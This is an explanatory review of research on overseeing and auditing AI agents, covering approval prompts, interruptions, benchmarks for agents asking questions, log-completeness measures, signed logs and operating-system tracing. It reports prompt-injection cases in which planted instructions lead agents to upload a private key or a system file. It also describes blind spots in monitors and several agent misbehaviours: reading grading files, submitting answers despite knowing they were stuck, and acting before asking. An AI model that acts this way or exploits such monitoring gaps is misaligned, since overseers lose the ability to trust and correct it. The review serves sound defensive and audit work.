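Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference from the full log was small enough to be due to chance. The better screens took about twice as long to read as the short description, and people found them more tiring.

The shop could use the same approach for refunds. A prompt that contains only `issue_refund order=7731 amount=160.00` looks routine, but adding "This would be the third refund of $160 on an order that cost $480" would give the supervisor a reason to look into it.

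People in these two studies did much better than Anthropic's testers:

| Study | Reviewers | Unsafe or unrequested actions shown | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, every action approved separately | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

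The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and some of Yan's participants may just have wanted the lounge pass. But the frequency of dangerous requests probably matters. Someone who sees one at every second or third prompt has a reason to keep looking. A developer may answer hundreds of prompts without seeing any, which is closer to the conditions in Anthropic's experiment. Short studies full of dangerous requests therefore probably overstate how well people would do at work.

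### Interrupting a run

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's autonomy study found that Claude Code users move towards this approach as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

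In a typical case from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked the agent to change a README file, which describes a project. The agent started running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring their agents. Another possibility, which it also mentions, is that they take on harder tasks that need more correction. The reasons for interrupting provide little evidence that people are catching dangerous actions:

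| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped to ask | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To add technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To get missing passwords or access | 12% |
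| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories, which Claude assigned, do not show how many. An interruption also has to come in time. The payment service in the earlier example answered in 0.9 seconds, too fast for a supervisor watching the screen to stop the refund. Long turns are hard to supervise because few people watch a screen for that long. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

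Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would prefer that regulators focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in lighter rules, but its experiment does support the case against mandatory approval. The interruption data are much weaker evidence for replacing approval with monitoring, because they do not include how many harmful actions the watchers missed.

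### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also involve a person by asking a question. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked questions more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic notes that it may not have asked at the right moments.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this directly by removing or contradicting several essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, for a total of 1,131 gaps. For example, a task might require the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race without defining "quick". The agent could call the `ask_human` tool, which supplied the missing fact only if the question was about one of the gaps.

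The benchmark penalizes both silence and constant questions. Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. The score combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80%. If only 8% of its questions are relevant, its score is 14.5%.

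Four leading models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the facts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for them. OpenAI's models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. In 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. An auditor with access to the chain of thought could look for this pattern.

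Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 79.7. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts. In real use, an agent usually gets one attempt, and the person it asks may be busy or wrong.

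The benchmark also shows that approving a plan at the start is not enough, because most of the gaps in its database tasks became apparent only after the work had begun. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 these tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

Timing matters most when an action is irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. It had to get both right, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

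Some agents raised the problem only after they had acted. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. Liu and colleagues therefore check the tool calls as well as the agent's final message. Suppose the shop's agent issued the $480 refund and then asked the supervisor whether it should. A transcript search for approval questions would find the question, but only the order of events would show that it came too late.

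## Measuring whether a record is complete: the Auditable Agents framework

*Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues, April 2026) presents a way to measure whether an agent's record is complete enough to audit. They start from the verdict an audit should produce, work out what the record must contain to support that verdict, and define measures of how much of the required content a given record holds.

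### The audit verdict and its five properties

The verdict has five parts, V = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), and each part requires a different property of the record:

| Part | Property | Auditor's question | Answer for the $480 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | Action recoverability | What happened? | The agent refunded $480 on order 7731 |
| *c* | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It was the second attempt, after a block and an approval |
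| *ν* | Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Yes, with the $200 rule |
| *r* | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The support agent, acting on the customer's request, with the supervisor's approval |
| *σ* | Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Yes, because the log is signed |

A log can include every tool call but leave out the approval, or contain enough to check every rule but not show which agent delegated the work. The other four properties depend on integrity, because a detailed log proves little if anyone could have edited it.

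Nian and colleagues argue that no sixth property is necessary. They treat timeliness, for instance, as part of policy checkability, and privacy as a constraint on how a company collects evidence. They offer no formal proof and accept that other kinds of agent, such as robots, may need more properties. The privacy constraint can leave an auditor without essential fields, just as OpenTelemetry's default settings omit tool arguments.

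### The seven measures

Six of the measures are fractions or totals:

```
action coverage           =  relevant actions with any record
                             / all relevant actions

record fidelity           =  average share of the necessary fields
                             that survive, over the recorded actions

phase coverage            =  phases that the record reveals
                             / all phases that occurred

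gap burden                =  total length of the other phases

policy decidability       =  rules that the record can settle
                             / all rules

attribution completeness  =  relevant actions with a full chain
                             / all relevant actions
```

Relevant actions are actions that matter to a policy, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handoffs. A phase is an unbroken series of steps of the same type. The record shows a phase only if an auditor can tell from it that the phase occurred and what type it was. The auditor may measure a phase's length in steps or in time. A full chain runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started the work.

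The first four measures form pairs because each can miss a problem that the other in its pair detects. A log that records only "tool called" for every call has 100% action coverage and near-zero fidelity. Phase coverage of 90% could mean one missing step or a thousand.

The seventh measure is a scale of integrity:

| Level | Protection | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign |
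| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify the record without relying on the system that produced it |

A run is auditable if its record meets a threshold on each of the seven measures, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. Each company sets its own thresholds, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how to choose them. They also define three measures without thresholds: the time between a violation and when the record can reveal it, the average length of the recovered chains, and the time needed to verify the record's integrity.

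Some conventions for special cases are generous. For example, a company with no written rules gets a policy decidability of 100%, because it has no rules that can't be decided from the record.

### The refund in numbers

Suppose the shop's log keeps the lookup, the successful refund and the email, but has lost the payment service's reply:

```
look_up_order   order=7731                    ok
issue_refund    order=7731   amount=480.00
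send_email      order=7731   type=refund      ok
```

The run contained five relevant actions: the lookup, the blocked refund, the supervisor's approval, the successful refund and the email. The calculation below assumes that each action is a separate phase and needs three fields: who or what carried it out, the details of the request, and the result. The only policy is the $200 rule.

The second column of figures is for a complete, signed record. The third is for the same record without the supervisor's answer, which can be missing when software records a request for approval but not its result.

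| Measure | Three-line log | Full record | Full record without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Record fidelity | 89% | 100% | 93% |
| Phase coverage | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gap burden | 2 steps | 0 | 0 |
| Policy decidability | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Attribution completeness | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Integrity level | 0 | 3 | 3 |

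The log's fidelity is (1 + 2/3 + 1)/3, or 89%, because only the refund lacks a field. The two missing actions don't lower it, since fidelity covers only recorded actions. Attribution completeness is zero because the log records the tools but neither the agent nor the customer.

The log omits only two steps, the blocked attempt and the approval, but in the earlier trace of the same run they took up 662.8 of the 669.1 seconds, or 99% of the time.

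The results also depend on choices the auditor makes beforehand. If each action also needed a timestamp, the log's fidelity would fall from 89% to 67%. If the block and the approval counted as one phase, phase coverage would rise from 60% to 75%. The shop could raise its policy decidability from zero to 50% by adding an easy rule, such as "look up an order before refunding it", which an auditor can check from the sequence of lines in the log. Two companies' scores are therefore comparable only if both publish their lists of actions, fields, phases and rules.

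### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The last column of the table shows why high coverage isn't enough. The record contains all five actions and 14 of their 15 fields, but the shop can't use it to answer the only question it cares about.

In the framework, checking a rule against a record has three possible outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable. Let *F* be the set of fields that the rule requires, and *R* the set of all fields recorded for the steps that bear on it. An auditor can decide the rule only if

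*F* ⊆ *R*

If even one required field is missing from every relevant step, the rule is undecidable. This follows almost directly from the definition of "required", so the proof takes only a few lines, and Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep.

The gap is usually in the log's format. If the shop's format has no field for a supervisor's answer, the $200 rule is undecidable for every large refund the shop has made. Keeping the logs longer, or recording more events in the same format, would not help. The missing field would also affect every other rule that depends on a supervisor's consent.

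The list of required fields can vary by case. A $60 refund complies with the $200 rule whatever a supervisor said, so an auditor needs only the amount. Applying one fixed list to every refund would make some easy cases look undecidable.

Even a record with all the fields may not be enough to reach a verdict. If the log contains a supervisor's answer about order 7702, the field exists, but an auditor still can't tell whether anyone approved the refund on order 7731. The record also needs an identifier that links each approval to its tool call.

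The framework covers only rules that a program can check, such as "A refund above $200 needs prior approval." It excludes rules like "Do not reveal anything that could identify the customer," because somebody has to judge what the agent's words reveal.

### A missing phase or a missing record?

The refund was easy to score because the example lists everything that happened. A real auditor usually has only the record. Action coverage, phase coverage and attribution completeness all divide by the number of actions or phases that occurred, and an auditor cannot get that number from an incomplete record.

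Nian and colleagues acknowledge this problem for phase coverage. If a log contains no approval, the measure cannot show whether the supervisor was never asked or the answer wasn't recorded. They suggest that each phase may need explicit start and end markers, but leave the problem open. The shop's harness could, for example, write "approval not required" beside every refund of $200 or less. A refund with neither that line nor an approval would then point to a fault in the harness or the log, though the fault could be a failure to write the marker itself.

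*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, first released in June 2026) found no agreed definition of a complete trace in the work it surveyed. It considers completeness especially hard to measure because the missing part of a trace is unrecorded. It suggests running agents in a test environment where a reference harness records everything, then scoring the ordinary trace against that record. Outside a test environment, an auditor can look for independent evidence below the harness, in the operating system.

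### Hash-chained and signed logs

Integrity is easier to check than completeness. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the previous fingerprint:

```
h1 = hash(h0, "look_up_order  order=7731  ok")
h2 = hash(h1, "issue_refund   order=7731  amount=480.00")
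h3 = hash(h2, "send_email     order=7731  type=refund  ok")
```

If someone later changes 480.00 to 180.00, the second entry no longer matches *h2*. Replacing *h2* with a new fingerprint breaks the match with *h3*. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from that point on, so someone else needs to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint. Digital signatures make forgery harder because the forger also needs the secret key.

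The protection starts only when the shop applies it. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log cannot prove that nobody altered it earlier.

A chain can also be intact but incomplete. If a crash wipes out the last entry, the remaining two still match their fingerprints. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests how often this happens in a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. The service writes each decision to a hash chain before it answers, and returns an error if it cannot. Shaw's test program compared the chain with its own list of every request, an independent count that an ordinary auditor lacks.

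Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision the service returned was in the chain. In a control experiment, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions that the service had already returned, at least one in each of five runs, and every chain still passed verification. If one of those decisions had allowed a refund, the money could have gone out with no record of who authorized it.

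The opposite error was much more common. The chain contained 287 decisions that the service failed to deliver and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A recorded "allow" therefore doesn't prove that a refund took place. The shop would need separate entries for the start and outcome of the call, like those Agentao's rules require.

At low load, the server spent about 45% of its time per decision writing the entry that this guarantee requires. One customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second before responses became too slow, which would be more than enough for a shop's refunds. Shaw took these measurements on one laptop and did not test a power failure.

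Whether the record is complete also depends on a setting. When the service cannot record a decision, its client software can either refuse the call or, by default, let it run and save a note that it ran without a decision. A shop that wanted no refund without a record would have to change that setting.

### Before deployment: 617 security findings

Nian and colleagues support their framework with evidence from three tools, all built by members of the same group. The tools apply at different times: before an agent goes into use, while it runs, and afterwards.

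The first, described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), is a scanner that reads an agent's code and configuration files without running them. It looks for exposed passwords, tool servers with excessive access, and paths by which text from a user or model could reach a dangerous command. In six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Of all the findings, 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it.

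The scan did not calculate any of the seven measures, and none of its 617 findings measures logging. Nian and colleagues use the findings as a proxy, arguing that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since an attacker who can run commands on a machine may also be able to edit its logs. But a project's trace can be excellent or missing whether or not its tools are safe.

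The number of real flaws is also uncertain. On a benchmark its makers assembled, the scanner found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised six false alarms. It did worse on OpenClaw, a large open-source assistant that Nian and colleagues scanned separately. Of 680 raw findings, automatic sorting marked 615 as likely false positives, and only 31 were ultimately confirmed. Most of the false positives arose because OpenClaw trusts its plug-ins by design, so the rate may not apply to the other six projects. Still, only 134 of the 617 findings in those projects were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

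*AgentLens* (2026), which presents another auditing tool, points out that a flaw in the code may never be triggered when the agent runs. It also reports that Agent Audit identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a platform for building agents. Nian and colleagues call the 617 findings a conservative lower bound, but that would be true only if nearly all of them were genuine.

### During the run: the Aegis gate

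The second tool addresses the objection that good records would slow agents down. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a gate that holds each tool call until it has reached a decision:

1. Software inside the agent's program intercepts the call and sends the tool's name and arguments to the gate.
2. The gate extracts all text from the arguments, including text buried up to 32 levels deep. It treats anything deeper as suspicious.
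3. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as commands that delete a database table, and then applies the operator's own rules.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as pending. A pending call waits up to five minutes for a person's answer.
5. It records the decision in a hash-chained log and signs the entry, which puts the log at integrity level 3.

Such a log could record both the block on the refund and its approval. But the shop would need a longer waiting time, because its supervisor took eleven minutes to answer.

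Across 1,000 calls, checking each one at the gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model usually takes at least a second to reply, so users would not notice the delay. The tests ran on a local deployment, and a gate in a distant data center would take longer to respond.

The security results are weaker evidence. The gate blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but Yuan and colleagues chose them from documented techniques that the gate's patterns largely cover. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%.

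The gate also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries that used "or" to combine conditions, which resembles a common attack. An agent that writes many such queries could have a much higher false-positive rate.

None of these tests checked whether the log was complete. Unlike Shaw, Yuan and colleagues did not interrupt the gate partway through a decision. The gate also cannot detect calls that bypass its software. Its log covers actions, approvals and rule decisions, but it often identifies only the immediate caller, not the earlier agents that delegated the work.

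Nian and colleagues use Aegis to illustrate their Auditability Card, a short form that an agent's makers could publish. Five of its six questions cover the five properties, and the sixth covers what happens if logs are missing. For Aegis, the answer to the sixth is that it has no built-in way to recover them. The card would help buyers compare products, but the makers fill it in themselves, and a description such as "tool calls with full arguments" doesn't show how many calls are missing from the log.

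### Afterwards: attribution from the text alone

The third tool is for cases where the logs are gone. Suppose several agents write parts of a report and someone pastes the finished text into an email. The email no longer shows which agent wrote which part. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, hide that information in the choice of words:

1. Each agent has a secret key. While the agent writes, the key makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely.
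2. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window of *w* tokens along the text. For each agent *a*, the auditor calculates an average score, *f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*), where *x*ⱼ(*a*) measures how well token *j* fits that agent's key and the sum covers the window that starts at token *t*.
3. Where the agent with the best score changes, the auditor marks a boundary between two authors.

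With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 73% to 77% for the best method that used only the wording. The hidden signal did not significantly affect the agents' scores in arithmetic and school mathematics.

A harder test used transcripts of failed runs, in which a language model had to name the agent responsible for the failure:

| Condition | Correct agent named |
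|---|---|
| Names present in the transcript | 33% to 54% |
| Names removed, no hidden signal | 0% to 4% |
| Names removed, then recovered from the signal | 22% to 24% |

The ranges cover three ways of prompting the model. Recovering the names restored roughly half of the accuracy lost by removing them, but an auditor who relied on the result would still blame the wrong agent about three times in four. Much of that error does not come from missing logs, since the model often failed even with the names present. Whether a trace is complete is therefore a separate question from whether it is enough to find the fault.

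The method must be set up before the loss, because every agent has to add the signal as it writes. Adding it requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, so a company that rents its model would probably need the provider's help. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge it.

Most importantly, the method recovers who wrote a text, not which actions occurred. In a system with several agents, it might show which one wrote the email to the customer, but not that the harness blocked the first refund or that a supervisor approved the second. Later analysis cannot recover a field that was never recorded and left no trace in the surviving text.

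Nian and colleagues have not yet combined the three tools in a complete audit or measured all five properties on one deployed system. Their evidence supports parts of the framework separately, and none of it comes from a commercial product.

### What two surveys found

Work outside this group also lacks a complete test. *From Agent Traces to Trust* surveys 71 works and catalogs 25 benchmark entries. Some benchmarks test whether a source supports an agent's claim, some whether an agent resists planted instructions, and some whether a program can find the step that caused a failure. None tests the whole chain, which runs from the evidence an agent read, to its tool calls and memory, to its effects on the outside world and any later repair. The survey also compares observability systems, and no protection against tampering is reported for any of them.

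The survey followed citations from 15 chosen works, so it may have missed a suitable benchmark. The survey team also judged the benchmarks itself, without an independent second reviewer. The finding is stronger as a description of what researchers usually test than as proof that no complete test exists.

The survey also explains why more detailed logging cannot answer every question about responsibility. A harness can record that the agent looked up the order and then issued the refund, but not whether the agent would have acted differently if the lookup had returned a lower price. To find out, someone has to change the lookup result and rerun the agent. A full score on attribution completeness means an auditor can follow the chain of callers, but that chain may not show what caused the mistake.

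Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026 in a survey published in November. They compared 16 approaches to logging and found an uneven pattern:

| Usually recorded | Recorded less consistently |
|---|---|
| Individual calls to models and tools | Links between agents, or between an agent and an outside service |
| Inputs, outputs, times and costs | The agent's reasoning and the permissions behind an action |
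| Events inside the agent's own software | Events at its boundary, together with the context from inside |

The right-hand column contains much of what an auditor needs for lifecycle coverage, policy checkability and attribution. The survey concludes that a detailed log may not provide sufficient evidence, which agrees with the proposition about missing fields. This agreement is useful because the survey comes from a different group and draws on a much wider set of systems.

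"Auditable Agents" also warns that when logs from several products are converted into one format, entries with the same structure may not have the same meaning. One company's harness might write `approved=true` when a supervisor clicks a button, and another's might write it when a stored rule lets the call through. After conversion, both fields would count as present, and both records could score 100% for fidelity and policy decidability, even though only the first would show that a person had agreed to the refund.

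## Comparing the agent's trace with what the computer did: ExecWeave

An auditor needs a second record to count the actions missing from a trace. The operating system can provide one, because programs depend on it to start other programs, open files and connect to networks. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that collects these events and tries to match them with the agent's tool calls.

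### One recorded command, several effects

When an agent runs a shell command, the harness typically records the command, its output and whether it succeeded. It doesn't follow what the command does next. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the shell tool comes with a warning to the model that the harness does not track which files a command touched.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, give an example of what this can hide. An agent has to find fake references in a bibliography. An attacker has added a line to the agent's instructions that directs it to run a script called `sync_cache.sh` first. In simplified form, the two records are:

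```
Agent's trace
  bash      scripts/sync_cache.sh     exit=0

Operating system
  start     sh        scripts/sync_cache.sh
  open      curl      /home/ubuntu/.ssh/id_rsa
  connect   curl      drop.example.net:443
  start     python3   scripts/validate_citations.py
```

The second file is the user's private key, which can give access to other computers, and the script uploads it to a stranger's server. The script then runs the check that the task called for, so the agent's work continues normally. The trace is accurate, but its only line records a success.

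Most hidden effects are harmless. In a real run of the same task, one recorded piece of code looked up seven titles and made 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications. But even ordinary effects can get around a guardrail. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that writes a script containing `git commit` and runs it later. A check that looks for that command in tool calls would miss the commit.

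### How ExecWeave joins the two layers

ExecWeave collects events from several sources and keeps the original records separate:

| Source | What it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | Prompts, replies, tool calls, results and subagents | Anything the software doesn't expose |
| Model server | Requests and their identifiers | The inside of a remote service |
| Portable collector | Repeated snapshots of processes and connections, plus notices of file changes | Short-lived processes; which process changed a file |
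| Linux tracer | File and network requests by each traced process | Processes outside the traced family |

An optional program then tries to match each shell command to a process:

1. It extracts the name of the program from the command. It gives up on some commands, such as certain ones that chain several programs together.
2. It searches for processes that started within three seconds. The search period ends sooner if the tool call finishes or the agent issues another command.
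3. It keeps the processes whose program name or arguments fit the command.
4. If exactly one process remains, it adds a link. If there are none or several, it adds nothing.

The result is a graph that connects agents, tool calls, processes, files and servers. For the stolen key, it could include this path:

```
agent ─── tool call ┄┄┄ sh ─── curl ─┬─ id_rsa
                                     └─ drop.example.net
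```

The solid lines come from the original records, and the dotted line is ExecWeave's inference. Repeated events share a line with a count, so 17 openings of one file appear as a single line marked 17.

Each finding also gets an evidence grade, from A for a directly traced system event to D for an inference, or U if the evidence is unclassified. A finding that relies on several pieces of evidence gets the grade of the weakest one. An auditor could therefore have grade A evidence that `curl` opened the key, but at best grade D evidence that this tool call was responsible.

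### What the evaluation measured

Wong and Chen tested ExecWeave only on Linux. They measured how often the portable collector misses brief events, how the matching rule handles difficult cases and how much the collector slows a program down. They did not report what share of an agent's effects ExecWeave recovers or how often its links are correct in real runs, and they did not compare it with other products.

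To test for missed events, they started a process with a known lifetime and checked whether the collector recorded it. Each row below covers 30 attempts:

| Process lasted about | Time between snapshots | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 |

A small file can upload in a fraction of a second, so the portable collector could miss the theft of the key entirely. The Linux tracer follows system requests instead of taking snapshots, but Wong and Chen did not include it in this test.

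ExecWeave tested its matching rule on artificial event records. When several processes fitted a command, the rule added no link, as intended, while a version that had to choose the nearest process made false links. But when the true process was missing and one similar process remained, the rule could link the command to the wrong one. Every short-lived process that the collector misses therefore creates an opportunity for a false link. A simpler rule that compared only the program's path did equally well on these records, so there is no evidence yet that the more elaborate matching helps.

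The overhead tests compared identical work with and without the portable collector:

| Workload | Median time without | Median time with | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 409% |
| Medium | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85% |
| Long | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62% |

These figures include startup, which affects the small workload most. The programs only handled files and started other processes. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less, but Wong and Chen did not measure that.

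The ExecWeave paper reports one run with real agents, using the AutoGen framework and a small model on the same machine. ExecWeave recorded all four model requests and produced a graph with 60 nodes and 61 links. Three links joined agents to the framework's own process. The run confirmed that the parts work together, but it did not test whether ExecWeave can match a shell command to the program it starts.

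### Watching from the kernel: AgentSight and later tools

An earlier tool, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), avoids snapshots. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts them, so it doesn't depend on the harness to record either the messages or what the computer did.

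AgentSight links a system event to a model's reply using three clues: whether the event's process descends from the agent, whether it came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether the same file name, address or command appears in both. A second language model then reviews the combined record for signs of trouble. In one case study, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the reviewing model identified the attack.

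The slowdown averaged 2.9% across three coding tasks, far below ExecWeave's figures, though the workloads differ. Zheng and colleagues call the links definitive, but their evidence is three case studies and they did not measure an error rate.

A half-second time limit also excludes delayed effects. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds a malicious script to the computer's hourly schedule. The scheduler's process then starts the script, possibly long after the agent has stopped. AgentSight would neither collect the event nor link it to the agent.

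AgentLoupe instead attaches a label to each exchange with the model. Any file the agent writes as a result carries the label, and so does any process that later opens that file. In a test of the scheduled attack, the labels led from the final network connection back to the original request. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on the same machine. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels go missing or spread to unrelated work.

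*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar labelling system with an ordinary agent trace. In the test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated monitoring program later read it. The trace from Langfuse ended inside the agent's application, while Agent-Warden rebuilt the full chain in all 120 runs. In separate stress tests, its average slowdown was 0.2% to 3.5%. All 120 runs repeated one prepared scenario, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of activity. Agent-Warden's file labels can also disappear when the computer restarts or runs short of memory.

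### How much do ordinary records miss?

None of these tools has produced a general figure for the share of effects missing from agents' traces. The available measurements cover only particular kinds of gap.

Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. System records showed activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them (18%), such as contacting an irrelevant web service. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade it. The tests did not detect this behavior, but some of it may have been visible in the agent's trace.

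ExecWeave also included tasks with malicious scripts, and the agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. Fixed rules applied to the system events caught 14 of the attacks and raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without an attack. The other four attacks added a hostile address to the project's Git settings, inside a folder the agent was allowed to change. These events were recorded, but no rule covered them.

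*Before the First Edit?* (Thupakula, 2026) studies a planning system meant to step in when a coding agent first tries to edit source code, using a trigger that monitors the editing tool. In 239 of 500 runs with one harness, the trigger recorded nothing, yet 136 of those runs ended with changes to existing Python files. In seven of these, the agent happened to read the same file immediately before and after a shell command, and the text had changed. The others lack direct evidence of when the change occurred.

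In separate experiments, Thupakula took a fingerprint of every Python file before and after each action. This second record takes far fewer resources to produce than kernel tracing. It shows which action changed a file, but not whether a script read a private key or contacted a server.

File and process records don't show some omissions, because they happen in the messages between the harness and the model. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) logged these messages outside the harness and compared the log with 365 of the harnesses' own unaltered records. It found 33 records that would mislead a reader, nearly all from the coding harness SWE-agent. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused them and saved neither the reply nor the refusal. The calls never ran, so they had no effects on the computer.

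### Using a second record to estimate omissions

Dai and colleagues also tested a hash chain by making a harness omit or invent part of its record in 28 runs. The chain passed verification every time. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28 runs, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026).

An auditor should compare the agent's trace with the outside log in both directions, looking for events missing from the trace and for events in the trace that the log doesn't contain, which may be invented. Using this method with rules fixed in advance, Dai and colleagues found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

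The outside log may have gaps too. Suppose the shop's trace contains 80 refunds from one month, a separate network log contains 90, and 72 appear in both. The trace is missing at least 18 refunds. The overlap also makes it possible to estimate how many both records missed, using a method called capture-recapture:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 80 × 90 / 72 = 100

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two records, and *m* is the number of refunds in both. The trace contains 72 of the network log's 90 refunds, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all refunds, there were 100. The two records contain 98 different refunds, so about two refunds are missing from both.

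The calculation assumes that the records lose events independently. If an outage had erased another 20 refunds from both records, the three numbers would be unchanged, and the estimate would still be 100 when the correct total was 120.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested a version of this method by replaying agents' sessions and shutting down parts of the logging system. The estimate's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, too few to establish the target success rate of 90%.

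The third record in this test was the final state of the system, including any messages sent out. Without it, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The other two logs had gone down at the same time, so they tended to lose the same actions.

In simulations, Theodoro found several other ways for the estimate to fail without any warning in the result:

| Problem | How often the interval contained the true number |
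|---|---|
| Matching actions by what they did, in one environment | 40%, compared with 95% using exact identifiers |
| Logging a script of many actions as one call | 76% |
| Losing 12 consecutive actions together | 56% |
| Losing 20% more of the actions that the final state doesn't reveal | 19% |

The first two problems apply to ExecWeave. It matches commands by name and time, and a harness usually logs a script as one call. For a reliable estimate, both records would need to list the same kind of action, with an identifier passed from the tool call to its effects.

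### Remote effects, purpose and simultaneous work

An operating system records only what happens on its own computer. Its records could show that the shop's software contacted the payment service, but not whether the customer received the $480. They also can't show what tools do on outside servers.

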